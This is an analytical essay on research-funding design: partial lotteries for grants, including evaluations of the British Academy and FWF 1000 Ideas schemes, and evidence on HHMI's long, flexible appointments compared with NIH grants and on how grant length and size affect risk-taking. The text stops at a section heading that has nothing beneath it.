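Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can afford 30. In a full lottery, nobody reviews the proposals and each has a 30% chance. In a threshold lottery, which the British Academy uses, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough. If 50 pass, each has a 60% chance. In a middle-band lottery, which the Swiss foundation uses, the best 10 proposals win outright, the worst 50 lose, and the other 40 enter a draw for the remaining 20 places, so each has a 50% chance.

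The table shows what each method would achieve if the best 10 proposals were worth 10 each, the middle 40 were worth 6 on average and the worst 50 were worth 2.

| Method | Funded outright | In the draw | Chance in the draw | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lottery | 0 | 100 | 30% | 132 |
| Threshold lottery | 0 | 50 | 60% | 204 |
| Middle-band lottery | 10 | 40 | 50% | 220 |
| Ranking, if the panel can't tell the middle 40 apart | 30 | 0 | – | 220 |
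| Ranking, if the panel partly can | 30 | 0 | – | 240 |

In the last row, the 20 middling proposals that the panel prefers are worth 7 on average and the other 20 are worth 5. A middle-band lottery therefore loses no value when reviewers are only guessing about the middle group, and loses about 8% of the total value when they know something about it. A threshold lottery loses more because some of the best 10 proposals will not be drawn.

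A funder can also hold the draw first and review only the proposals that win it. This lets the funder set the number of reviews in advance. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports on a German program that did this. The Volkswagen Foundation and FWF have funded a jury's favorites and then drawn a similar number of winners from the other good proposals.

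A middle-band lottery needs a rule for finding the middle band. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed one based on a statistical model of reviewers' scores:

score = overall average + proposal's quality + reviewer's leniency + random error

The model estimates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others, and these probabilities give its expected rank:

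expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

Suppose that proposal A has an 80% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, and that B has a 60% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, B's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. B and C are nearly tied, which a simple ranking of A, B and C would not show.

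The model also gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, a range with a 50% probability of containing its true rank. The funder sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford, and proposals whose intervals overlap the line enter the draw. Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from five Swiss fellowship panels in 2020. In medicine, five of the 14 proposals under discussion would have won outright, five would have lost, and four would have entered a draw for two places. The engineering and natural sciences panel would also have needed a draw, with four proposals for two places. The other three panels would not have needed one because the gap at the line was clear enough.

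The number of proposals in the draw depends heavily on the width of the interval. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice" to keep the draw small, because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would send more proposals into the draw, so those just outside the Swiss band may not be clearly better or worse than those inside it. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels applied random selection to only 8 of 134 applications.

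### Arguments for a draw

One argument for a draw is that it makes explicit the role chance already plays when reviewers' scores are noisy. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, describe the existing system as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They suggest that if NIH can fund 10% of applications, reviewers should pick the best 20 to 30% and a computer should choose among those at random. Applicants who lose would know that they had been unlucky, and politicians would see how much good research goes unfunded. But a noisy score still contains some information, so this argument supports a draw only among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart.

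Another argument for drawing lots is that a random draw is unbiased. When few proposals win, one reviewer's dislike of a person, institution or field can decide the outcome. That dislike cannot affect a proposal once it is in the draw, but reviewers still decide which proposals enter. In *Sceptics and champions*, a study of a small trial at the University of Leeds, Davies and Ingram ask whether a lottery merely moves reviewers' biases to setting the threshold for entry.

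A draw could also save effort. Reviewers would no longer have to agree on a precise ranking, and Fang and Casadevall propose dropping the panel meetings where reviewers argue over it. They also propose entering good proposals that lose in the next draw, so scientists would not have to spend months rewriting them. Applicants might spend less time polishing a proposal if polish no longer decided the result. But if a lottery attracts more applicants, total effort may rise even though each application takes less.

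For risk-taking, the most important argument for a draw is that it could protect unconventional work. Fang and Casadevall suggest that it may help new areas of research, because established fields have more members on review panels. Suppose a panel receives 50 novel and 50 conventional proposals of equal quality. It judges 20 novel and 30 conventional ones acceptable, but can fund only 25. If it ranks them and is biased against novelty, it might fund 5 novel and 20 conventional ones. A draw among the acceptable proposals would fund 10 novel and 15 conventional ones on average, doubling the novel share from 20% to 40%. The share stays below 50% because the panel rejected more novel than conventional proposals before the draw.

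This example also shows the limits of a draw. Apart from chance differences, the winning proposals will resemble the pool they are drawn from. A draw can therefore remove a penalty that reviewers would have imposed on novel proposals when choosing from that pool, but it cannot give novel proposals an advantage. If reviewers had no bias at that stage, replacing their choice with a draw would leave the average novelty of the winners unchanged.

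### Arguments against it

The most serious drawback of a draw is the loss of information, which is greater when reviewers know more about the proposals in it. A draw also cannot balance a portfolio. If ten of the 40 proposals in the earlier example test the same idea, about five of them will win, but a program officer could choose the best two and spend the rest of the money on something else. Funders could reduce this problem by holding separate draws for different topics. Fang and Casadevall suggest a separate draw for new investigators.

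A grant won by lot may also bring less prestige, which matters to scientists who rely on grants for promotion. FWF and the Volkswagen Foundation try to prevent this by not telling winners whether the jury picked them or they won the draw. This protects winners' reputations but gives up some of the honesty that supporters of lotteries value.

Lotteries also raise a concern about accountability, because a funder that draws lots can't explain why one good proposal won and another lost. Some people object to spending public money that way. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) blamed the slow spread of lotteries on agency staff and politicians who find them unpalatable. Still, a funder can publish its quality threshold, the odds and the method of the draw, which makes misuse easier to detect than when officials use their discretion. This safeguard works only if the funder accepts the result.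 At Leeds, staff planned to check the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage and to repeat the draw if it favored a privileged group. They did not need to repeat it, but such a rule gives officials back some of the power that a lottery is supposed to remove.

*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* adds that applicants might develop their ideas less thoroughly if luck decides the outcome. Supporters of lotteries see the same change as saved effort, but surveys suggest that it is uncommon. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, 69% said the lottery had not changed how they approached the application, and 75% said it had not changed how much time they spent on it. Lotteries therefore seem to save little effort and cause little carelessness, at least while funders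 ask for much the same application as before.

### Who applies

The British Academy's experience is the best evidence that a lottery can change who applies. In 2022, the academy began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants among proposals that its fellows judged good enough. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares applicants to the scheme before and after 2022 with applicants to two of the academy's fellowship schemes. It estimates that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. The number of applicants rose in every demographic group examined, and rose most among Asian and British Asian researchers.

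This estimate assumes that applications for small grants and for fellowships would otherwise have changed in the same way, although the schemes are quite different. One of the three researchers also works for the academy. But the increase was large. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports over 1,100 applications in the latest round, compared with about 600 before the lottery. Davies and Ingram cite a UK review in which applications to three funders also rose after they introduced lotteries, reportedly because applicants thought they had a better chance. If so, the extra applications reduced the chances that had attracted them. With a fixed number of awards, an increase from 600 to 1,100 applicants cuts the average chance of winning by almost half.

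The ethnic mix of winners changed too. Asian and British Asian researchers submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the lottery was introduced, and submitted 19% and won 17% afterward. Most of the rise in their share of awards came from the rise in their share of applications. If their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16%. The remaining gap between their shares of applications and awards must arise by luck or at the quality check, which about 60% of applicants pass, since a fair draw gives everyone who reaches it the same chance.

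Thomas and colleagues point out that a wider pool of applicants could broaden the "diversity of ideas" in research, but they measured applicants' characteristics, not their topics. The academy's figures show a less striking change across institutions. Independent scholars and researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London won 87% of awards under the lottery, up from 85% before it.

At Leeds, the lottery seems to have put some people off. Of the 12 applicants who answered a survey, seven said the lottery had not influenced their decision to apply, and three said it had made them more reluctant. The survey could not reach anyone the lottery had deterred completely. The trial was too small to show much else. Leeds funded 12 projects and chose only one of them by lot, from six proposals competing for the last place.

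The evidence from the Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! program, which funded unconventional ideas, concerns applicants' attitudes toward its lottery. They associated it with equal opportunities and less bias, but also worried about weaker projects and lost reputation (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*). These opinions matter because a funder needs scientists to accept its decisions, but they aren't evidence of whether the foundation ended up with more unusual research.

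### What a grant achieves

A lottery also creates a natural randomized trial, because chance alone decides who wins within the draw. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used New Zealand's draws this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

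The intervals are wide enough to include both a substantial gain and a substantial loss from winning, so the trial doesn't show that the grants had no effect. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, which would shrink the difference. More importantly, the trial compares having a grant with not having one. To learn whether a lottery chooses better or more novel research than a ranking, a funder would have to compare the proposals drawn with those reviewers would have picked from the same pool.

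### Austria's 1000 Ideas program

FWF launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 for research too speculative for its ordinary grants. By 2025 the programme had funded 107 of 1,135 applications, with grants of up to about €190,000 that usually last two years. FWF commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Technopolis, where Vingre and colleagues combined surveys, interviews and publication data.

Applicants send an anonymous seven-page proposal. Two members of FWF's board, who work in Austria, score it from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to an international jury, where two members review each one. If a proposal averages less but its two scores differ by more than two points, a juror may choose to read it, so an idea with one strong supporter gets a second chance. The jury then meets to pick some proposals to fund outright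 and others that are "worthy of funding". The board uses sealed letters to draw winners from the worthy group, about as many as the jury picked outright.

The evaluators surveyed applicants, and 62% of winners and 29% of unsuccessful applicants replied. Among those who replied, 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants thought a lottery acceptable for this program. Support for lotteries in other kinds of grant was lower, at 65% among winners and 39% among unsuccessful applicants. About half of each group associated the lottery with a higher risk of funding poor research, and similar shares thought it improved the chances of risky research. Fewer than one in five said knowing about the lottery had influenced their decision to apply, although some had not known about it.

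The program seems to fund risky work. Just over half of the winners said that their project would not have happened without the grant. The evaluators report that 21% had a failure, such as a hypothesis that the data did not support, but the group used to calculate that figure includes 25 people whose projects were still running. Among the 31 who gave a definite answer, 12 (39%) reported a failure.

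Vingre and colleagues also compared researchers' publications before and after the funding decision. They used several of the usual measures and found three main results:

- **Citations.** Winners' citations, adjusted for field and year, rose by 0.51 more than those of unsuccessful applicants, from a typical level of about 1.6. The 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 1.23, so the data show no clear gain but can't rule out a large one.
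- **Spread of citations.** Results varied more among 1000 Ideas winners than among winners of FWF's ordinary project grants, with standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.45.
- **Combinations of fields.** An index of how many different fields a researcher's papers draw on rose by 0.027 more for winners than for unsuccessful applicants. That is about a sixth of the index's standard deviation.

The evaluators attribute the wider spread to the funding, which would suggest that the program supports risk-taking. The spread is more likely a selection effect, in which the program attracts people whose work already has more variable results. Unsuccessful 1000 Ideas applicants had a standard deviation of 2.97, almost the same as the winners. The gap between the two programs was also nearly as wide among unsuccessful applicants (0.45) as among winners (0.56). The evaluators dismiss the gap among unsuccessful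 applicants because it was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the gap was zero.

The result on fields is better evidence that research changed, because winners and unsuccessful applicants had followed similar trends before the funding decision. The effect is modest, though, and statistically weaker in comparisons with ordinary project grants. Vingre and colleagues call the index "novel interdisciplinarity", but it measures the variety of fields a paper cites, and a paper can cite many fields in a familiar combination. Two measures closer to novelty, the disruption index and the distance of a paper's text from earlier work, showed no clear change. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the lottery, since the program also uses anonymous review, small grants and an explicit tolerance of failure.

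### Did the lottery favor novel applicants?

The evaluators go further and conclude that the lottery itself made past citations matter less and novelty matter more. Vingre repeats in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery "changes what gets funded". The claim rests on a comparison of applications inside and outside the draw. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower an applicant's chance of funding was when a feature of their past publications was one standard deviation higher.

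| Feature of past publications | Outside the draw | In the draw | 95% interval in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.2 | −15.8 | −28.7 to −2.9 |
| Variety of fields cited | −2.0 | +10.5 | 0.5 to 20.5 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 | −1.5 to 106.7 |
| Distance from earlier texts | −2.0 | +3.3 | −13.8 to 20.4 |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 | −30.9 | −142.6 to 80.8 |

In a fair draw, every true effect in the third column is zero. Because the letters are sealed, citing many fields can't raise an applicant's chances, and having highly cited papers can't lower them. Yet the estimates suggest both effects. Outside the draw, past citations had almost no connection with success, so a lottery could do little to reduce reliance on them. Inside the draw, they appeared to greatly reduce an applicant's chances, so their apparent effect was larger there, not smaller.

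Chance is one possible explanation. The pool was small, as the evaluators warn, and two of the intervals include changes of more than 100 percentage points, which are impossible. With five independent tests, a fair draw would produce at least one statistically significant result about 23% of the time, but two or more only about 2% of the time. The five measures here are related, so the probability of two or more is higher than 2%.

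The way the evaluators prepared the data could also have contributed. They kept only the first successful application from anyone who had ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, but every application from people who never won. Suppose 40 people enter a draw with even odds. Twenty of them never enter again, and ten of those win, a success rate of 50%. The other 20 enter a second time if they lose. Ten win on the first attempt, five win on the second, and five lose twice. After the evaluators' adjustment, this group has 15 wins and 10 losses, a success rate of 60%, because the adjustment removes the earlier losses of people who later won. FWF lets people who lose in the draw resubmit, so if researchers who cite many fields resubmitted more often, a fair draw would seem to favor them. Differences in the odds from year to year could also create a false pattern if the model did not fully adjust for them.

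The lottery may still have helped unconventional applicants by removing a penalty. Outside the draw, applicants who cited a wider variety of fields did slightly worse. But most of the proposals outside the draw were ones the board or jury thought too weak, so this result can't show how the jury would have chosen among the worthy ones. The survey gives some reason to doubt that the jury was cautious. Among applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. If the jury preferred risky ideas, replacing more of its choices with a draw would make the program take slightly less risk. But the first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

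In its response to the evaluation, FWF said it would set its criteria for using lotteries in advance, report on them afterward, and consider drawing lots among equally strong applications in other programs. FWF could test the evaluators' claim with little extra work by asking the jury to rank the worthy proposals before each draw and keeping the ranking sealed. Comparing the jury's top choices with the whole pool would show whether the draw had removed a penalty on novel work. Later, the winners' results would show whether the jury's ranking had predicted which projects would succeed. FWF draws only about ten winners per call, so it would have to combine data from many calls to get a clear answer.

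## Howard Hughes investigators compared with NIH grantees

Lotteries and golden tickets change which proposals win, but a funder can also change the terms of the winners' funding. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which supports a few hundred biologists on unusually generous terms. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with accomplished NIH-funded scientists and found that the HHMI group later wrote many more highly cited papers. They designed the comparison to test Manso's earlier theory of how to pay people to innovate.

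### Why tolerating failure might encourage exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modeled a worker who, in each of two periods, can use a known method, try a new one or make no effort. Manso mostly had company managers in mind, but scientists face a similar choice. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds. The new method at first looks less likely to succeed, but one success would show that it is probably better. A worker who explores therefore tries the new method first, keeps using it if it succeeds and goes back to the known method if it fails.

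Let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *q* the new method's chance on the first try, and *r* its chance on the second try if the first succeeded. The expected numbers of successes are then

known method twice = 2*p*

new method first = *q* + *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*

Suppose that the known method works 60% of the time, and that the new one has a 45% chance of always working and a 55% chance of never working. Over two periods, a scientist who sticks with the known method can expect 1.2 successes. One who tries the new method can expect 0.45 in the first period, and in the second 0.45 from continuing after a success and 0.33 from going back after a failure, or 1.23 in total. Exploring is slightly better, despite its worse odds at the start, because the scientist learns from the first attempt which method to use in the second. The advantage would grow with more periods.

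Now suppose that the funder stops paying after a first-period failure:

| | Known method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues after a failure | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Funding ends after a failure | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Scientists who try the new method lose more from this rule, because they fail more often at first and then cannot go back to the known method. A scientist who wants as many successes as possible will now choose the known method. One whose salary depends on renewal has an even stronger reason to choose it, since the chance of renewal is 60% with the known method and 45% with the new one.

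A bonus for early success has the same drawback. A bonus for succeeding twice in a row favors exploration, because the explorer has a 45% chance of earning it and the scientist who plays safe has only a 36% chance. In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that gets people to explore pays for sustained success, for recovering from a failure, and sometimes even for the early failure itself, but not for an early success alone. In the example, a first failure is about 1.4 times as likely if the scientist explored, while two successes are only 1.25 times as likely, so failure is the better sign of exploration. The funder also has to commit in advance. Manso shows that a series of short contracts either costs more or can't induce exploration at all.

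Tolerating failure also has a drawback in the model, because it protects workers who fail through lack of effort. The threat of losing the job can therefore hinder exploration when workers are mainly tempted to play safe, or help it when they are mainly tempted to do nothing. On this theory, HHMI's terms make sense if its investigators would work hard under any terms, which is plausible for people with their records but less certain for scientists in general.

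Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand and could search for a better location. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that participants whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended up at the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those on ordinary performance pay. Participants had much less at stake, however, than a scientist who could lose a laboratory.

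José Luis Ricón, who criticized the HHMI study at length on the blog Nintil, describes a model that supports less patient funding. In this model, by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), a funder that wants breakthroughs should start many projects and drop the unpromising ones early. Ricón objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. If scientists propose ambitious work only when they expect enough time to finish it, a funder known for dropping projects early will receive fewer ambitious proposals.

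### What an HHMI appointment offers

HHMI describes its approach as "people, not projects". Investigators become its employees but keep their laboratories and posts at their universities, and they can change the direction of their research. HHMI pays their salaries and gives them research budgets and access to money for equipment. The investigators in the 2011 study had five-year appointments. The American Society for Cell Biology reported that the 2018 investigators were the first to get seven years.

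The table compares these terms with those of the R01, NIH's standard grant.

| | HHMI appointment | R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years in the 1990s, seven since 2018 | Usually three to five years |
| Purpose | The researcher's work as a whole | A project with specific aims |
| Renewal | Over 80% | About 45% |
| First review | Lenient | Competitive |
| After losing renewal | Two more years of support | Support stops |
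| Money | About $1 million a year | Roughly a third of that |

The HHMI renewal rate and the dollar amounts come from Ricón, and the dollar amounts are for around 2020. The R01 renewal rate comes from Azoulay and Greenblatt and covers grant cycles between 1980 and 2015.

The official terms overlap in length, but HHMI investigators can expect their support to last longer. After two reviews, 64% of investigators would still have their appointment at a renewal rate of 80%, while 20% of R01 holders would still have the same grant at a rate of 45%. Ricón puts the median HHMI investigator's total support at 16 years. HHMI's scientific leadership decides on renewals after a panel assesses the work, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. Azoulay and colleagues found that the second review depended much more on performance than the first, which investigators thought was mainly a check that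 they had taken on new and uncertain projects. This is close to Manso's ideal contract, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

The two kinds of funding are less distinct than they appear in the table. Many HHMI investigators also hold NIH grants because HHMI does not cover all their costs, so the study compares scientists who have both HHMI and NIH funding with scientists who have only NIH funding. R01 holders also have some unofficial freedom, since they often spend part of a grant on work other than the proposed project.

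Ricón also disputes the study's claim that a typical R01 cycle lasts three years. By Ricón's count, fewer than one in ten R01s is that short, and this was already true when the study appeared. Ricón suggests that the figure came from pooling grants awarded between 1960 and 2002. The study may therefore understate NIH's funding horizon today. However, the recent fall in NIH's success rates has made R01 support less secure. NIH (2026) attributes the drop in new awards partly to paying for more grants up front, which ties up money that could have funded other scientists.

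### How the study compared the two groups

Azoulay and colleagues tracked publications through 2006 by 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995. Universities nominated the candidates. HHMI's judges looked for signs of independence, especially a high-impact paper that the candidate's former mentor did not coauthor, and treated NIH funding as a sign that the candidate could manage a laboratory.

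The main control group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked with NIH funding. A smaller group of 92 held MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects. MIT News reported that, in a simple comparison, HHMI investigators wrote about as many papers in the top 5% by citations as the MERIT group and 50% more in the top 1%.

The gap with the prize winners was wider, but much of it existed before HHMI appointed the investigators. Ricón calculates from the study's figures that the average future investigator had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the average prize winner. By the end of the period studied, the ratio was 2.65.

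The study adjusted for the earlier gap in two steps. It first estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from recorded characteristics, including sex, degree, type of laboratory, career age and NIH funding. It also counted high-impact papers on which the scientist was last author, the usual place in biology for the head of the laboratory. The researchers then gave more weight to prize winners who looked like HHMI investigators. A standard weight for this purpose is

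weight = *e* / (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the estimated probability of appointment. A prize winner with a 50% probability gets a weight of 1, while one with a 10% probability gets 0.11 and barely counts.

The second step was a before-and-after comparison, with the weighted prize winners as the control group. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a permanent gap in talent, but not differences that were already growing.

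### More hits and more flops

These are the study's preferred estimates, compared with the prize winners:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +96% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper | +35% |

Azoulay and colleagues emphasize the last row, the "flops". They argue that if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people, these people should have had more hits but not more failures. If the investigators had started to take bigger risks, one would expect both to increase.

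This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because HHMI investigators also published more papers overall. Suppose a scientist would have written 100 papers under NIH terms, including 20 flops and 2 in the top 1%. The estimates imply 139 papers under HHMI terms, including 27 flops and about 4 in the top 1%. The share of flops barely changes, from 20% to 19%, while the share of top papers rises from 2% to 2.8%. A general improvement in quality should have reduced the share of flops, so the nearly constant share is a mild sign of greater risk-taking. But a growing laboratory would also produce more minor papers without taking more risks. Neither count includes failed projects that never led to a paper.

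The study also used papers' keywords to measure changes in subject matter. The keywords that investigators brought into their work were about 10% more varied than those of the prize winners, MIT News reported. The overlap between a scientist's keywords before and after the appointment date was about 18% smaller for investigators, according to Ricón's summary of the raw figures. A wider range of journals also cited their work. These results suggest that investigators moved into new subjects.

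It is less clear whether the subjects were new to science as well as to the scientist. Azoulay and colleagues tested this by estimating how appointment affected the average age of a paper's keywords. Most of their estimates show investigators using newer keywords, but the simple before-and-after comparison found no statistically significant effect. Ricón dismisses the difference as "about 0.027 years". That figure is probably a coefficient from a model of percentage changes, so it would mean about 2.7%, which is still small.

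### Did HHMI pick winners or make them?

The strongest reason for doubt is that HHMI's judges knew things the study could not measure. They could interview candidates and read their papers closely, whereas the researchers had only counts of publications and grants. Ricón points out that the study's model explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and thinks the rest is probably not random. The low figure alone does not show that the results are biased, because if the rest were luck, the comparison would be almost as good as a randomized trial, and luck does seem to play a large part in panel decisions. The results are biased only to the extent that the judges detected real promise that was missing from the data.

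Even if the judges were only modestly able to detect promise, regression to the mean could produce a large false effect. Suppose that investigators and weighted prize winners each wrote four top papers in the years before appointment. The judges chose investigators who can sustain that rate, but the prize winners had been lucky and usually write two. In the next period, the investigators write four again and the prize winners write two. HHMI would then appear to have doubled the investigators' output in the before-and-after comparison, although it changed nothing. Ricón makes the same point with fund managers, since a list of recent top performers will include both skilled and lucky ones. The prize winners' output of top papers did fall after the appointment date, which fits this explanation, and Ricón notes that the study does not explain the fall.

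Azoulay and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that HHMI simply selected scientists who would have explored new topics anyway. Before the appointments, the two groups were well matched in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them. Similar, and sometimes the same, people judge the early-career prizes and the HHMI competition, so HHMI's panel is unlikely to be much better at spotting scientists who are about to branch out. Candidates also could not apply for themselves, which makes it less likely that adventurous scientists sought out HHMI.

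The first reply is the most persuasive, at least for the results on keywords. The second is weaker, because the prize panels met earlier in the candidates' careers. HHMI's judges had several more years of work to go on, so they could have chosen better even if the same people had sat on both panels. On the third, Ricón notes that universities know what HHMI likes and can nominate adventurous scientists. eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019) explains that scientists now apply directly, so the third reply also would not help a new study. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a "more nuanced selection story" in which judges are good at identifying scientists who will push the frontier outward.

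The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. Combining weighting with the before-and-after comparison gives a near doubling in top-1% papers, while the before-and-after comparison alone gives a 43% increase. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted version is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment.

The raw ratios give a rough check. If they are career totals, and if prize winners wrote half of their top papers after the appointment date, a rise from 2.28 before appointment to 2.65 overall means that investigators wrote about 3.0 times as many top papers as prize winners in the later period. That is 32% above the earlier ratio, much closer to 43% than to 96%. An effect of 30 or 40% would still be impressive for a change in funding terms, but regression to the mean could explain part of that too.

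### Money, prestige and better students

Even if HHMI caused the whole improvement, the freedom to fail may not have been the reason. Investigators also had more money for staff and equipment, which would probably lead to more papers under any terms. Their total funding rose by less than the HHMI budget suggests, because they relied less on NIH over time. Before appointment they had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prize winners, and by the end they had 0.82 times as much. They may therefore have spent less time on grant applications, which would be a benefit of security rather than of risk-taking.

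Prestige could also have helped. The title of HHMI investigator may bring a scientist's papers more attention, and so more citations, without making them better. It also attracts talented students and postdocs. MIT News reported that the average HHMI investigator trained 1.13 scientists who went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the average prize winner. Azoulay and colleagues think young scientists with a taste for exploration probably chose to join HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the gain came from moving talented people between laboratories. HHMI's terms would still have made those laboratories more productive, but extending the terms to every laboratory would not give them all better students.

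Prestige and money explain the increase in citations more easily than the change in keywords. A richer or more famous laboratory has no obvious need to leave its old subject, although it can afford to add a new one. The study is therefore reasonably good evidence that the full package of HHMI terms helped outstanding biologists do more influential work and move into new areas. It is poor evidence of how large the benefit was, and it can't show which terms produced it.

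HHMI could improve on this evidence by releasing data on candidates who narrowly missed appointment, who should resemble the appointed investigators more closely than the prize winners did. GEN's *HHMI names 26 new investigators while investing $300M in their work* describes a competition with nearly 1,000 eligible scientists, so there should be plenty of strong runners-up. Choosing some investigators by lot from the finalists would be better still. Ricón has urged funders to introduce this kind of explicit randomization.

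### Could NIH do the same?

In 2009, when the study was still a working paper, Azoulay told MIT News that it was "the first word on the topic, not the last" and did not mean that NIH should turn into HHMI. Much of the value of science comes from refining earlier discoveries, and shorter, more closely defined grants may suit that work. Azoulay called the right mix of exploration and refinement an open question.

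The 73 investigators were also among the most successful biologists of their generation. Each already had at least one top-5% paper when appointed, while some of the prize winners had none. By the end of the period, one investigator had 144 top-1% papers, nearly four times as many as the most successful of the 393 prize winners. Those papers made up about a tenth of the HHMI group's total. Less successful scientists may have fewer good ideas that they lack the money and time to pursue. Some may also need the pressure of renewal more than HHMI's investigators did, and Manso's model predicts that tolerating failure would help them less.

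Copying the whole package would also be expensive. GEN reports that each new investigator will receive roughly $11 million over seven years, or about $1.6 million a year. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* counts 5,885 researchers who won R01s in fiscal 2025. Giving each of them that much would cost about $9.2 billion a year, a quarter of everything NIH awarded in grants. R01s last several years, so several times as many people hold one at any given time, and funding all of them at that level would probably use up NIH's whole grant budget. Some of HHMI's terms, such as a lenient first review or a gradual end to funding after a failed renewal, would cost much less. But HHMI's investigators received all of the terms together, so their success can't show whether NIH would benefit from adopting one or two.

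## Grant length, size and freedom taken separately

The cleanest way to separate the effects of HHMI's long terms, large budgets and freedom would be to give similar scientists real grants that differ in only one of these. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, judged this too expensive, since the median grant at large American universities is worth $300,000. Existing grants are hard to compare in this way, because very few last longer than six years and the longer ones are usually larger too. Myers and Tham therefore asked professors about hypothetical grants.

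### What professors say they would do

They emailed about 130,000 professors at some 150 US universities and analyzed answers from 4,175 who do research. They asked each professor to imagine a grant for any research, with a randomly chosen amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a randomly chosen length between two and ten years. Respondents then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five: pursue riskier projects, work faster, move in new directions, expand ongoing projects, or make their work more accurate.

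Just over half of the professors chose riskier projects, and grant length made almost no difference on average. But its effect differed between tenured professors, who have permanent jobs, and untenured ones. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that doubling the length made tenured professors about 4 percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects, and had no effect or a slightly negative one on untenured professors. By the same calculation, extending a grant from five to seven years, as HHMI did, would make tenured professors less than 2 percentage points more likely to choose them.

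Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant matters little to someone whose university will evaluate them before it ends. This is plausible, but tenure was not randomly assigned. Tenured professors tend to be older and better known, and either could explain the difference between tenured and untenured professors.

A tenfold increase in grant size raised the share of professors who would expand ongoing projects by about 6 percentage points. It lowered the share who would move in new directions by about 4 points, although that result could be due to chance. This may be because a new line of research needs scarce inputs, such as the right postdoc, which make it hard to spend more than the small amount needed to try an idea.

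In another experiment, the same professors saw a short grant and a longer one, and stated the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. Myers and Tham summarized the answers with the formula

value of a grant = amount<sup>*γ*</sup> × length<sup>1 − *γ*</sup>

and estimated *γ* at 0.77, which means that a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in time. For an extra year on a grant of $780,000 over three and a half years, the average professor would give up about $57,000, or 7%.

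Both experiments vary a grant's total amount separately from its length, so a longer grant pays less per year, which makes length look less valuable. For example, $780,000 provides $223,000 a year over three and a half years, but only $97,500 a year over eight. HHMI's longer appointments, by contrast, add years of full support. The estimates imply that doubling both the length and the total, which keeps the annual budget the same, would make professors in general about 2 points more likely to choose riskier projects, and tenured professors about 5 points. These effects are still small. The experiments also can't show whether freedom matters, because every hypothetical grant included it.

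Respondents' answers had no consequences for them, and only 3.3% of those contacted completed the survey. The salaries they reported mostly agreed with public records, and a statistical correction for who replied barely changed the estimated trade-off between money and time. These checks reduce the concern that the answers were careless or unrepresentative, but respondents who answered honestly could still be wrong about what they would do.

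Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* describes an NSF survey in which 96% of grantees said longer grants would make them better able to pursue high-risk ideas. Those grantees knew what NSF was asking about and had an obvious interest in saying yes. In the first experiment by Myers and Tham, each professor saw only one grant, so nobody could tell that length was under study. Their result is more believable than NSF's, but it may understate the effect of grant length for a funder planning to replace most of a scientist's support. The average respondent already had $431,000 in guaranteed research money for the next five years and expected to raise $549,000 more, so one additional grant would not free them from fundraising.

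### A reform of a German prize

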